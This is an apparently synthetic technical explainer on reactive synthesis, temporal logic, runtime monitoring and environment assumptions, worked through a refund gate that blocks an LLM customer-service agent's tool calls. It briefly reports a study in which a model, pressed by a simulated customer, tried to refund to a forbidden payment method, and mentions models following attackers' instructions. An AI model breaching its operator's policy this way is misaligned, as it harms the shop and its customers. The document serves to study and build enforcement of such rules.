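# Synthesis and Verification of AI System Components from Formal Specifications under Environment Assumptions

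## Specifications, environments and guarantees

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for showing that software or hardware meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which checks only the inputs tried, a proof covers every input that its premises allow. Engineers have long applied these techniques to circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied them to agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools.

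Such a proof usually covers a single component, which is a part of an AI system with defined inputs and outputs, such as a model, a tool, a policy checker or a controller. The component's environment is everything whose behaviour it does not control. A component is guaranteed by construction if it is derived from its specification by a procedure that can only produce components meeting that specification. The guarantee still depends on premises, mostly about the environment, and if these are false in operation, the proof may be worth very little.

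### A gate for refunds

One small component will serve as the example throughout. A shop runs a customer-service agent that can propose refunds. Instructions in the agent's prompt do not reliably make it follow the shop's rules. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a policy that allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. When a simulated customer pressed for PayPal instead, the model tried to send the money there.

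The shop therefore puts a gate between the agent and the payment system. A gate is a component outside the language model that permits or blocks each proposed tool call. This gate has two inputs. The input req signals that the agent proposes a refund, and ver signals that an identity service reports the customer verified. The gate has three outputs: ask (request verification), run (execute the refund) and deny (refuse it). At each time step, the gate reads its inputs and then sets its outputs.

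### Traces and temporal logic

A trace is the sequence of inputs and outputs that one run produces. In the trace {req, ask}, {}, {ver, run}, {}, {}, …, for example, the agent proposes a refund, the gate asks for verification, and two steps later the service answers and the gate pays. Traces in this theory are usually infinite, because a gate or a circuit has no natural last step. If an execution ends, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, extend it by repeating its final state forever; the traces here continue with empty steps instead.

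A property is a set of traces, and a component has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. An infinite set can't be written out trace by trace, so specifiers describe it in a logic. The standard choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977. It adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

| Formula | Reading | True at a given moment if | Example |
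|---|---|---|---|
| □φ | always φ | φ holds now and at every later moment | □¬(run ∧ deny): the gate never executes and refuses at once |
| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ holds now or at some later moment | ◇ver: verification arrives sooner or later |
| ○φ | next φ | φ holds one step later | □(req → ○ask): the gate asks one step after each proposal |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment before that | ¬run U ver: no refund before verification, which does arrive |
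| φ W ψ | φ weak-until ψ | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds for ever | ¬run W ver: no refund before verification, which may never arrive |

The shop wants two things from its gate. It must not pay unverified customers:

□(run → ver held at some earlier or present moment)

This is the safety rule. And it must not sit on requests for ever:

□(req → ◇run)

This is the progress rule. The safety rule refers to the past, but it can be written equivalently as ¬run W ver, which uses only future operators. The catalogue *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* lists that form under "precedence" and the form of the progress rule under "response". *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) sorted 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and matched 92% of them to a short list of patterns. Response was the most common pattern, with 245 cases, while precedence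 had 26.

Standard specification patterns can still allow behavior that their users did not intend. Dwyer and colleagues point out that precedence and response do not pair events one to one. A single ver therefore permits every later refund in the trace, and a single run discharges three pending requests. Neither rule requires a request before a payment, so a gate that executes a refund in every step after the first ver, requested or not, satisfies both. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives a similar example, an arbiter, which is a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. The specification requires that every request eventually get a grant and that the clients never hold grants together. A circuit that ignores its inputs and alternates grants forever satisfies it.

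The progress rule is also stricter than a real shop would want, because the gate must eventually run a request even after denying it. Changing ◇run to ◇(run ∨ deny) would fix this, but it would also allow a gate that denies every request. We use the strict version here because it shows most clearly where the gate depends on its environment.

### Safety and liveness

The two rules are different kinds of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider define P as a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a trace in P. A violation therefore occurs at a specific step, which for the refund gate is the first step in which run holds and ver has not yet held.

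A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P. The progress rule is a liveness property because, however long a request has been waiting, the gate might still pay in the next step, so no finite trace shows a violation.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the "until" formula ¬run U ver combines the safety property "no refund before verification" with the liveness property "verification eventually happens". The shop's full specification also has safety and liveness parts, which need different proofs.

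To prove safety, one looks for an invariant. Suppose the gate keeps one bit of memory, sets it when ver arrives, and executes refunds only while the bit is set. The statement "if the bit is set, ver has held" is true at the start and every step preserves it, so the safety rule holds for all inputs. Proving liveness requires an argument that the wait must end, typically based on a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink forever. Nothing inside the gate supplies such a quantity, because the wait ends when the identity service answers, and the gate does not control that service.

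### Synthesis, verification and monitoring

There are three things one can do with a specification, and they differ in what one already has.

Reactive synthesis starts from the specification alone. An algorithm constructs a component that meets the specification against every behaviour of the environment, or reports that no such component exists. A specification is realizable if at least one such component exists. Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957, and the standard solution treats it as a game in which the environment picks inputs, the system picks outputs, and a winning strategy for the system is the finished component. As Finkbeiner notes, synthesis removes the need to implement the component by hand. Someone must still write the specification by hand, as the arbiter example shows.

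Verification starts with both a component and a specification, and aims to prove that the component meets the specification. Model checking does this automatically by examining all runs of a finite model of the component, and it returns a counterexample trace if any run breaks the property. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to agents. A language model writes its plan as restricted Python code, and a translator turns the code into a finite-state model before any tool runs. A model checker then tests the model against rules such as "isolating a host requires approval" (safety) and "an open ticket is eventually closed" (liveness). If the check fails, the language model receives the counterexample as feedback for repairing the plan. The translator treats each loop as a free choice between another round and an exit. This keeps the model finite and does not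 hide violations that arise across rounds of a loop, but the check can reject some safe plans.

A model checker's verdict applies to the model, which the running software may not match. Monitoring can help check whether it does. A runtime monitor is a program that reads the trace as the system produces it and gives a verdict on the part seen so far. It needs no model, so it also works on black boxes (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008, *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*). However, a monitor checks only the current run, whereas model checking covers all runs of the model.

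Their monitors return true, false or inconclusive. For the refund safety rule, the verdict starts as inconclusive. It becomes false if run comes before ver, and true once ver arrives without an earlier run, since no later event can break the rule. For the progress rule, the verdict is always inconclusive, because a pending request may succeed in the next step and a satisfied trace may continue with a request that nobody ever pays. Leucker and Schallhart split this verdict into two provisional values, "presumably true" when nothing is pending and "presumably false" otherwise. Another option is to rely on the fact that an agent's session ends. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, interpret their formulas over finite traces, so an obligation still open at the end of the session counts as a failure.

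The gate is an enforcement mechanism, meaning a monitor that can also block actions. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined this characterisation by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The gate controls ask, run and deny, but only observes req and ver. The safety rule is enforceable because it forbids only run, which the gate controls. The gate could not enforce a rule that the agent must never propose a refund for an unverified customer, because it sees the proposal only after the agent has made it.

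### Assumptions imply guarantees

The two refund rules conflict if the identity service is permanently down. When the agent proposes a refund, the progress rule requires a run at some point, but the safety rule forbids every run because ver never comes. No gate can satisfy both rules, so the specification is unrealizable. Better programming would not help, because the specification requires progress even if the environment never provides what progress needs.

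The remedy is an environment assumption, a statement about the environment on which the guarantee depends. An example is □(ask → ◇ver): whenever the gate asks, verification eventually follows. The guarantee is the statement about the component that must hold whenever the assumption holds; here it is the pair of refund rules. The specification then has the form

assumptions → guarantees

and a simple gate meets it. On a request from a customer not yet verified, the gate asks; it remembers the open request; once ver has held, it pays. In the terms of *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018), an assumption picks out a non-empty set of environment strategies that the component's designer considers possible, and the component has to succeed against each strategy in the set. Whether this particular assumption is a sensible one is a different matter. It is false of an impostor, who should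 never pass verification, and impostors are the reason for having the gate. How to choose assumptions better is the subject of a later section.

A well-known weakness of the implication form is that every behaviour of the component is equally correct when the assumptions are false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) distinguish four cases, according to whether the assumptions hold and whether the guarantees are met. Only the case where the assumptions hold and the guarantees are not met counts as failure. Their example is a flight control system synthesized on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification.

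For the refund gate, the consequence can be worse than a stoppage. If the shop strengthens the assumption to "ver follows within three steps of ask", it becomes a safety property, which a finite trace can violate. After one slow answer, the implication is true whatever happens next, and a synthesized gate may pay every refund from then on without verification. The original "eventually" version carries less of this risk because no finite trace can show that it has failed.

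A second loophole is that a component may itself cause the environment assumption to fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win if no player is injured, then injures one in the last minutes of a losing match.

Part of the damage is easy to avoid here. The safety rule never needed the assumption, as the invariant argument showed, so it can stand outside the implication:

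safety rule ∧ (assumptions → progress rule)

The simple gate also meets this stronger specification. During an outage it leaves customers waiting, but it does not pay strangers. Not every specification can be divided this cleanly, and what a component should do after an assumption fails needs more discussion.

### The model as part of the environment

The gate's environment includes the user, the tools and the language model itself. The specification represents the model only as a source of req signals. The proof of the safety rule covers every possible sequence of inputs, including those produced when the model hallucinates an order or follows an attacker's instructions. Kamath and colleagues similarly treat the model only as a function that takes a non-empty string and returns a non-empty string. The gate has one bit of memory, and it can be proved correct without proving anything about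 the model's billions of parameters. The shop can also replace the model without redoing the proof, provided the gate's inputs and outputs keep their meaning.

However, the boundary between component and environment is a choice. Xiao and colleagues draw it around the agent, so tool calls belong to the component, while tool results, user input and permissions belong to the environment. In their refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization, and the guarantee is that the agent's refunds stay within the authorized limit. An unmodified language model alone provides no basis for believing this guarantee, but a gate in front of the tools enforces it by blocking calls that would violate it.

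A guarantee about one component is also much narrower than a guarantee about the system. The shop wants, roughly, refunds to go only to the customers entitled to them. The gate's safety rule contributes to that, but several other conditions must also hold. The identity service must report ver only for people who are who they claim to be. The payment system must accept refund instructions only from the gate, or the agent could pay by another route. The verified person must also own the order in question, a condition that a rule about ver and run does not include. Kamath and colleagues include this last condition in their own rule for reading order details, which requires that an earlier authentication succeeded and that the authenticated user matches the order's owner.

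Some of these statements deserve more confidence than others. Bloem and colleagues observe that a typical system mixes synthesized parts, which are correct by construction, with parts written by people and trusted in good faith. It also includes physical processes and human operators, which they advise treating with scepticism. In the refund system, the gate belongs to the first group, the payment software to the second, and the customer to the third. The language model does not clearly belong to any of them. The safety rule holds whether or not the model is trustworthy, but useful service depends on the model. If it never proposes a refund, both rules hold on every trace, but no customer gets any money back.

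## Building a component from its specification

A person designed the simple refund gate in the previous section by thinking about its two rules. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm designs the component instead, treating the specification as the rules of a game.

### The synthesis game

In each round the environment sets req and ver, and the system then sets ask, run and deny. The rounds go on forever and produce a trace, and the system wins if the trace satisfies the specification. A strategy is a function from the inputs seen so far to the next outputs. It is a winning strategy if the system always wins by following it, whatever inputs arrive.

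A winning strategy that needs only finite memory is already a program, usually in the form of a Mealy machine. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) defines a Mealy machine by a finite set of states S, a start state and two functions: δ: S × inputs → S gives the next state, and λ: S × inputs → outputs gives the current step's outputs. Translating the machine into software or a circuit is routine.

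Realizability is a stronger condition than consistency. The two refund rules are consistent because some traces satisfy both, such as any trace with one request, one verification and one payment in that order. They are still unrealizable because the environment need not produce such a trace. Two early attempts at synthesis from temporal logic overlooked this difference by searching for a satisfying trace, which assumes that the environment cooperates.

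Whether a specification is realizable also depends on the order of moves within a round. A gate can satisfy the rule □(ask ↔ req), "ask exactly when a request is present", if it reads its inputs before choosing its outputs, but not if it must choose its outputs first. Published definitions differ on this order, so a result that a specification is unrealizable holds only for the order it assumes.

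Büchi and Landweber solved Church's synthesis problem in 1969 by showing that an algorithm can always determine which player wins, and that the winner has a strategy with finite memory. Their specifications used a logic that quantifies over points in time and sets of points. The time needed to translate its formulas into automata can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials, and as Finkbeiner recounts, Larry Stockmeyer predicted in 1974 that any search for an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed". Using Pnueli's linear temporal logic (LTL) instead greatly reduces the worst-case time, but it remains high. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is complete for doubly exponential time, meaning that an algorithm with that running time exists and no algorithm does fundamentally better on all specifications.

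### Why full LTL takes doubly exponential time

The two exponentials come from separate translations. The first turns a formula of length n into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Each state records a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The formula has about n subformulas, which form about 2ⁿ subsets, so the automaton can have exponentially many states.

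This automaton is nondeterministic. For the formula ◇□¬req, "at some point the requests stop for good", it guesses at which step the last request has passed, and it accepts the trace if some guess is right. A game cannot use such guesses, because the system has to choose its outputs now, while a correct guess depends on inputs that the environment has not yet chosen. Every sequence of moves must therefore lead to a single position. This requires a deterministic automaton, which in effect follows all the guesses at once. Safra's 1988 construction turns a nondeterministic automaton with k states into a deterministic one with 2^O(k log k) states, and Michel showed that this is optimal.

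Since k is about 2ⁿ, the deterministic automaton has doubly exponential size. A formula of length 5 might give 32 states after the first translation and, even ignoring the logarithm and the constants, 2³² states after the second, which is more than four billion. The running time remains doubly exponential after solving the resulting game, because it is polynomial in the number of states and exponential only in the size of the acceptance condition, which is singly exponential in n.

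Model checking avoids the second translation because a single bad run refutes a given component, and a nondeterministic automaton for the negated formula is enough to find one. LTL model checking therefore needs only polynomial space, so checking a proposed component is far easier in the worst case than constructing one.

These are worst cases, and the automata for common rules are often much smaller. Finkbeiner works through the response property, which has the same form as the progress rule □(req → ◇run). Its deterministic automaton has two states, "nothing pending" and "request pending", and the system wins by granting in every step. That strategy would violate the refund gate's safety rule.

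### The GR(1) fragment

The bound of 1989 did practical harm. According to Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, it made synthesis look hopelessly intractable and discouraged many practitioners from trying it on any sizeable system. Their paper extends earlier work of the same title by Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar (2005), and both restrict the specification to a form that permits a cheaper algorithm. The form is Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1):

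(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ)

Here □◇p means that p holds infinitely often, and each pᵢ and qⱼ is a Boolean condition on a single moment. The pᵢ are liveness assumptions about the environment, and the qⱼ are liveness guarantees of the system. Both sides may also have initial conditions and safety rules that relate one step to the next. The safety rules don't need to appear in the formula above because they determine which moves are legal in the game.

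Bloem and colleagues give a small example of a lift that serves n floors. The environment controls the buttons and the system controls the lift's position. Under the safety rules, the lift can move at most one floor per step and cannot move up when no button is pressed. The liveness guarantee for floor j is □◇(bⱼ → fⱼ), which means that infinitely often, either the button on floor j is off or the lift is there. Since a button stays on until the lift arrives, this guarantee requires the lift to answer every call.

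Rules of the form "every request gets a response" are not in GR(1) form, but one extra bit of memory lets us express them in it. For the refund gate, a bit called owed becomes true when a request arrives and false when the gate pays. The progress rule then holds exactly if □◇¬owed does. More generally, the specifier may use any property that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express. This also accounts for part of the saving in computation, because the specifier supplies small deterministic automata and the algorithm avoids the computationally demanding determinization step. However, GR(1) limits what one can specify. A GR(1) specification contains a single implication, so one cannot demand separately that guarantee A follow from assumption A and guarantee B from assumption B when both assumptions concern infinitely repeated events.

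### The nested fixed point

The algorithm computes the set of winning states, meaning the states from which the system has a winning strategy. Its basic operation takes a set of states S and returns Pre(S), the states from which the system can force the next state into S: for every legal input there is a legal output that leads there. For a specification with one guarantee q, the winning states are

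νZ. µY. ⋁ᵢ νX. (q ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ Pre(X))

The symbols ν and µ denote greatest and least fixed points, which are sets computed by repetition. To compute a greatest fixed point, we start with all states and remove those that fail the condition until nothing changes. To compute a least fixed point, we start with the empty set and add states until nothing changes.

The innermost set, X, contains states where the system can safely wait. As long as the play stays in X without making progress, some assumption pᵢ is false at every step. If this continues forever, the environment has violated its assumption, so the system wins even though it made no progress.

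The middle set, Y, measures progress toward q. It grows in layers from the states where q holds, and a state joins a new layer if the system can force the play into an earlier one, possibly after a wait of the kind that X describes. Because µ builds Y up from the empty set, each state in Y has a finite layer number, which is the decreasing quantity that a liveness proof needs.

The outermost set, Z, ensures that the system can reach q repeatedly. The algorithm keeps a q-state only if the system can move from it to a state where it can reach q again. It removes states without such a move, which may cause it to remove others in the next round.

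With n guarantees, the formula has n copies linked in a ring, so that a state satisfying qⱼ must lead to one from which qⱼ₊₁ is reachable. The intermediate sets yield the strategy. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes it as one substrategy per guarantee, which the system uses in round-robin order. A counter tracks the current guarantee. The system moves to lower layers of Y until that guarantee holds and then advances the counter, or it waits in X while an assumption is false.

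### Solving the refund gate

The gate's game needs two bits besides `owed`. `verified` becomes true when the first `ver` arrives and stays true. `asked` becomes true when the gate asks and false when `ver` arrives. All three bits update at the end of each step. The safety rule restricts moves by making `run` legal only if `verified` is already true or `ver` is present in the current step.

Without an assumption, the system has to achieve □◇¬owed, and only the bits owed and verified matter. The set Z starts with all four combinations of their values.

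The first round removes the combination "owed, not verified", because the environment can withhold ver forever. This keeps run illegal, so the gate can never reach a state in which nothing is owed. The second round removes "not owed, not verified", because the environment can send req without ver and force the play into the combination just removed. The two combinations with verified remain, since the gate can then serve any owed request at once. The start state is not among them, so the specification is unrealizable. The computation also yields a winning strategy for the environment, which is to send one request and never verify anyone.

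Adding the assumption □(ask → ◇ver), which is □◇¬asked in terms of the bits, gives the specification □◇¬asked → □◇¬owed. This is GR(1) with one assumption and one guarantee. Z initially contains all eight combinations of the three bits. The first layer of Y contains the states in which nothing is owed and those in which a refund is owed and a question is open. When a refund is owed and a question is open, the gate can wait, because either ver never comes and the assumption is false, or it comes and the gate pays. The second layer contains the states in which a refund is owed and no question is open. From these, the gate can reach the first layer by paying if the customer is verified and by asking otherwise. Every state is now in Y, so none drops out of Z and the specification is realizable.

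Only three of the eight combinations occur if the gate asks as soon as an unverified customer's request arrives. They become the states of the finished machine:

| State | Inputs | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | neither | none | Idle |
| Idle | req only | ask | Waiting |
| Idle | ver only | none | Verified |
| Idle | req and ver | run | Verified |
| Waiting | no ver | none | Waiting |
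| Waiting | ver, with or without req | run | Verified |
| Verified | no req | none | Verified |
| Verified | req, with or without ver | run | Verified |

The next section discusses whether the assumption is true of real customers. If it is false, the machine stays in Waiting and pays nobody. It must not pay, because in the game of Bloem and colleagues the system has to obey its own safety rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its safety assumptions, and a broken liveness assumption does not release it. The refund gate has no safety assumptions, so its safety rule holds unconditionally, which is the separation made by hand in the previous section. The stronger assumption that ver follows within three steps is a safety assumption. Under it, the safety rule would no longer be guaranteed after the first late answer, because their construction leaves the controller's later outputs arbitrary.

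The machine in the table is one of many winning strategies, and a synthesis tool may return a different one. Some tools use bounded synthesis, which limits the search to machines of a given size and so favours small ones. For the two refund rules under the assumption, the smallest correct machine has a single state. It copies req to ask and ver to run. Every request triggers a question, which is answered under the assumption, and the answer triggers a payment, which always coincides with a verification. The machine also pays any customer who verifies an identity without having requested anything.

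The defect is in the specification. Adding the rule that run is legal only while a request is open excludes the one-state machine and keeps the one in the table. Even then, the smallest solution has just two states, because it does not store past verifications and instead prompts for a new one with each request, which a cautious shop might prefer.

### Polynomial or exponential?

Bloem and colleagues describe the complexity of GR(1) synthesis in two ways that seem to conflict. They call it quadratic, because their algorithm needs O(mnN²) next-step computations for m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, but they also call it exponential in the size of the formula. A direct implementation of the algorithm's three nested loops is cubic in N, and they save one factor of N by starting each loop from earlier results instead of from scratch. They add that earlier versions of the analysis gave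 too high a bound, which caused some confusion.

Both statements are correct because they use different measures of input size. A state assigns true or false to every variable, so b Boolean variables give N = 2^b states, as *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) states explicitly. The refund gate has two inputs, three outputs and three memory bits, which makes 256 states, although the hand solution could merge them into eight. Ten more signals would multiply the number of states by 1,024 and the quadratic bound by about a million. GR(1) synthesis is therefore polynomial in the size of the game and exponential in the number of variables, whereas full LTL synthesis is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

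How well this works in practice depends largely on how regular the sets of states are. The implementation by Bloem and colleagues stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of a Boolean function, so one next-step computation handles the whole set rather than one state at a time. They used it to synthesize an arbiter for a bus in the AMBA family, a real on-chip communication standard, though they describe the specification as modest in size.

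A refund gate for a real shop would also have to handle amounts, and integers do not fit into a fixed number of Boolean variables. Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem extend GR(1) to such data by computing the next-step sets with an SMT solver, a program that decides formulas about integers and real numbers. With infinitely many states, these sets can keep changing forever, so the loops are no longer guaranteed to end.

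### What the component can see

So far the gate has observed everything the rules mention. Suppose the shop now writes the rule it actually cares about, that no refund goes to an impostor. Whether the customer is an impostor is a fact about the environment that the gate cannot observe directly. The standard treatment, due to Reif, replaces each position of the game with the set of positions compatible with what the component has observed. If that set includes both an honest customer and an impostor, a payment would break the rule in the impostor's case, so the gate may not pay. The rule is then compatible with progress only if we also assume that ver arrives only for honest customers. Incomplete information does not change the complexity class of LTL synthesis, but modeling it shows which assumptions a rule about hidden facts depends on.

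Synthesis is much harder when several components receive different information. Pnueli and Rosner proved that it is undecidable even for two independent processes that each receive their own inputs from the environment. For a shop with separate gates for refunds and address changes, where neither gate has access to the other's inputs, no algorithm can decide in general whether a correct pair exists. The problem stays decidable if the processes can be ordered by how much information they have, as in a pipeline, but the computation required grows very quickly with the number of processes.

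### Tasks that end

Many agent tasks end after a few steps, and synthesis becomes simpler if the specification takes this into account. The logic LTLf interprets temporal formulas over finite traces. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy as winning if every play that follows it has a finite prefix that satisfies the formula. The algorithm translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton and checks whether the system can force a visit to a final state. It does this by computing a least fixed point, starting with the set of final states and repeatedly adding every state from which the system can force the play into the set. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but according to the paper this blow-up is rare in practice.

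They study an agent that receives a new goal in the middle of a task. The agent should not restart the old goal, since part of it may already be done. Their method advances the old goal's automaton through the history, combines it with the new goal's automaton, and solves the resulting game. If no winning strategy exists, the agent can tell that the goals conflict before it commits to the new one.

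The definition suits a component that decides when its own task is complete. It suits the refund gate less well, because the gate could satisfy the finite version of the progress rule by stopping as soon as no request is pending, and the shop needs it to keep handling later requests.

Obligation properties, which are Boolean combinations of safety properties and "eventually" properties over infinite traces, fall between finite tasks and full LTL. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) solves the game for these properties in linear time once the automaton has been built. In its experiments, the whole procedure performs about as well as synthesis over finite traces. The paper places 25 of the 55 specification patterns of Dwyer and colleagues in this class. The refund safety rule also belongs to the class, but the progress rule does not, because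 each request creates a new requirement.

### Circuits written by a reasoning model

Synthesis tools compete every year in SYNTCOMP, the reactive synthesis competition, which first took place in 2014. Its 2025 LTL track had 1,586 specifications and allowed 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each. The winner, ltlsynt, which translates formulas into automata and solves the resulting games, handled 1,297 of them. SemML, which uses machine learning to guide its search, came second with 1,295.

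Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, in *Natural Synthesis* (2026), tried a different method on the same specifications. After removing all comments and names that might hint at a solution, they gave each specification to a large reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering, and requested a circuit in the hardware description language Verilog. A model checker then checked the circuit against the specification. If it found a violating trace, the model received the trace and tried again, at most twice.

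| Method | No feedback | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | – | – |
| SemML | 1,295 | – | – |

With feedback, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the specifications, while the best dedicated tool solved 82%. GPT-5.5 was ahead even without feedback. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed one round of counterexamples to overtake the tools. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications with reasoning switched off, so most of its ability came from extended reasoning. In an earlier experiment by Egolf and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 229. That experiment gave the model a smaller reasoning budget and no counterexamples, asked for low-level circuits of logic gates, and left out unrealizable specifications. The comparison with the dedicated tools does not equalize computing resources, because the models run on a provider's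 servers. One call on a hard specification takes about four minutes.

The method works because checking a circuit is much easier than constructing one. The guarantee of correctness comes from the model checker, whose proof covers all input sequences, and not from how the model produces the circuit. The proof holds whether the model derived the circuit or half remembered it from a textbook. A wrong circuit wastes time but cannot be accepted as a solution, provided that the checker and the programs that translate the Verilog for it are correct.

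The same reasoning applies to unrealizable specifications, which no component can meet. For these, the model writes a circuit for the environment, with inputs and outputs swapped, and the checker verifies that no system can meet the specification when connected to it. For the refund rules without an assumption, this circuit could send one request and never send ver. Of the 1,392 specifications that GPT-5.5 solved without feedback, 752 were unrealizable and 640 realizable.

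A game-solving algorithm with enough time and memory always determines whether a specification is realizable. When the reasoning model finds no circuit, however, it remains unknown whether the specification is unrealizable or realizable but hard. This is the case for the 119 specifications that GPT-5.5 left unsolved. Schmitt and colleagues report that the checker ran out of time on a significant share of the open cases, so some of the rejected circuits may be correct.

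To learn from a counterexample, the model must also work out which part of the circuit caused the failure. Holzer and colleagues tested a related skill on machines synthesized from competition specifications. Given the full description of a machine, DeepSeek R1 predicted its next steps with 96% accuracy but identified the inputs necessary for a given output in only 32% of steps. In Schmitt and colleagues' tests of stronger models, however, feedback led to 75 more solutions for GPT-5.5 and 162 more for Gemini.

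They also attempted parameterized synthesis, in which one template has to work for any number of clients. One example is a detector that signals when all n clients have reported that they are finished, where a competition entry would fix n at a number such as 27. The two models produced templates that passed the tests for roughly 35 to 38 of 57 such specifications. The dedicated tools solved 19 of the 57 when n was fixed at its largest value in the competition.

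These results are fewer, and they also come with a weaker guarantee. Verifying a template for every n is undecidable in general, so Schmitt and colleagues checked individual values of n, up to the largest in the competition. A template that passes these checks is proved correct only for the values checked, although a counterexample at any value proves it wrong. For example, if a shop wanted one gate for n customers, the model's template might count open requests in a four-bit register. It could pass every check up to 15 customers, but with 16 open requests the count would wrap round to zero and the gate would treat all of them as settled.

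## Choosing assumptions about the environment

The refund gate became realizable only with the assumption □(ask → ◇ver), which states that verification eventually follows whenever the gate asks. The assumption was added because the progress rule needs it, not because of anything known about customers. Assumptions often enter specifications this way. According to *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), engineers typically build a specification step by step and add assumptions as they need them. Algorithms that compute assumptions also start from what the guarantees need.

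### Computing an assumption from a specification

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) shows how to take an unrealizable specification φ and compute an assumption ψ that makes ψ → φ realizable. The assumption should constrain only the environment and should be as weak as possible.

Their example comes from hardware design. A circuit has inputs req and cancel and one output, grant. Each request must lead to a grant at some later step, and grant must be low in the step after any cancel or grant. The specification is unrealizable because the environment can send cancel in every step. There are many candidate assumptions:

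| Candidate | Is it sufficient? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| □¬cancel | Yes | The synthesized circuit can simply ignore cancel |
| □◇¬cancel | Yes | Constrains the environment even when there are no requests |
| □(req → ◇¬cancel) | No | The environment can send a second request together with the first grant and then cancel for ever |
| □(req → ○◇¬cancel) | Yes | Constrains the environment only after a request |
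| □(req → ○◇(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | Yes | Weaker still, because a grant ends the environment's obligation |

Between the third and fourth candidates there are infinitely many others that are sufficient.

Chatterjee and colleagues measure how weak an assumption is by counting the environment moves it restricts in the synthesis game. They show two problems with instead calling an assumption weaker when it allows more traces. First, there may be no single weakest assumption. Suppose a system must either keep its output high until input a arrives or keep it low until input b arrives. Assuming that a eventually arrives is enough, and so is assuming that b does. The weaker assumption that one of them eventually arrives is not enough, because the system must choose between high and low before either input arrives. Second, weakening an assumption can rule out components that were previously correct,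 because the system must meet its guarantees on every trace the assumption allows.

In its first step, the algorithm computes the positions from which the system and the environment could still satisfy the specification by cooperating, and forbids every environment move that leaves this set. For example, suppose a system must set its output high one step after each input and must never keep it high for two steps in a row. If an input arrives while the output is high, the next output would have to be both high and low, so the algorithm forbids inputs at such moments. The forbidden moves form the unique smallest set that suffices for the safety part of the specification without restricting the system, and computing them takes polynomial time.

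The second step adds fairness conditions. A fairness condition on a move requires the environment to make that move infinitely often if the play returns to the move's starting position infinitely often. The algorithm begins with conditions on all environment moves and removes them one at a time, as long as the system can still win. To test this, it replaces the environment's choices at the affected positions with partly random ones. A random choice repeated infinitely often produces each possible outcome infinitely often with probability 1, so winning this random game with probability 1 corresponds to winning against a fair environment. For goals of the form "infinitely often p", each test takes quadratic time.

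The result is locally minimal, meaning that the algorithm cannot drop any remaining condition. Chatterjee and colleagues prove, by a reduction from 3SAT, that finding the smallest possible set of conditions is NP-hard. For the circuit with req, cancel and grant, the computed assumption is weaker than the first two candidates in the table and incomparable with the last two. Chatterjee and colleagues could not express this assumption in LTL, so they give it as an automaton.

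Other methods start from a counterstrategy, which is a winning strategy for the environment in the unrealizable game. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) writes a play of the counterstrategy and the guarantees it defeats as two contradictory formulas. It then computes an interpolant, a formula in their shared variables that explains the contradiction. The negation of the interpolant is a candidate assumption.

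### What the refund gate has to assume

The first step of the 2008 algorithm forbids nothing in the refund gate example. As long as the gate has not paid an unverified customer, the gate and the environment can still cooperate to satisfy both rules, because the environment can always send ver.

The second step leaves a fairness condition on one move, sending ver while an unverified customer is owed a refund. However, the game has a separate position for each possible last output of the gate, so several solutions are equally small. In one, verification eventually succeeds if the gate keeps asking while a refund is owed. In a second, it succeeds if the gate keeps silent, and in a third, if the gate keeps denying. Each makes the specification realizable, but only the first resembles a real identity service. The algorithm has no basis for preferring it, because the two refund rules do not mention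 ask.

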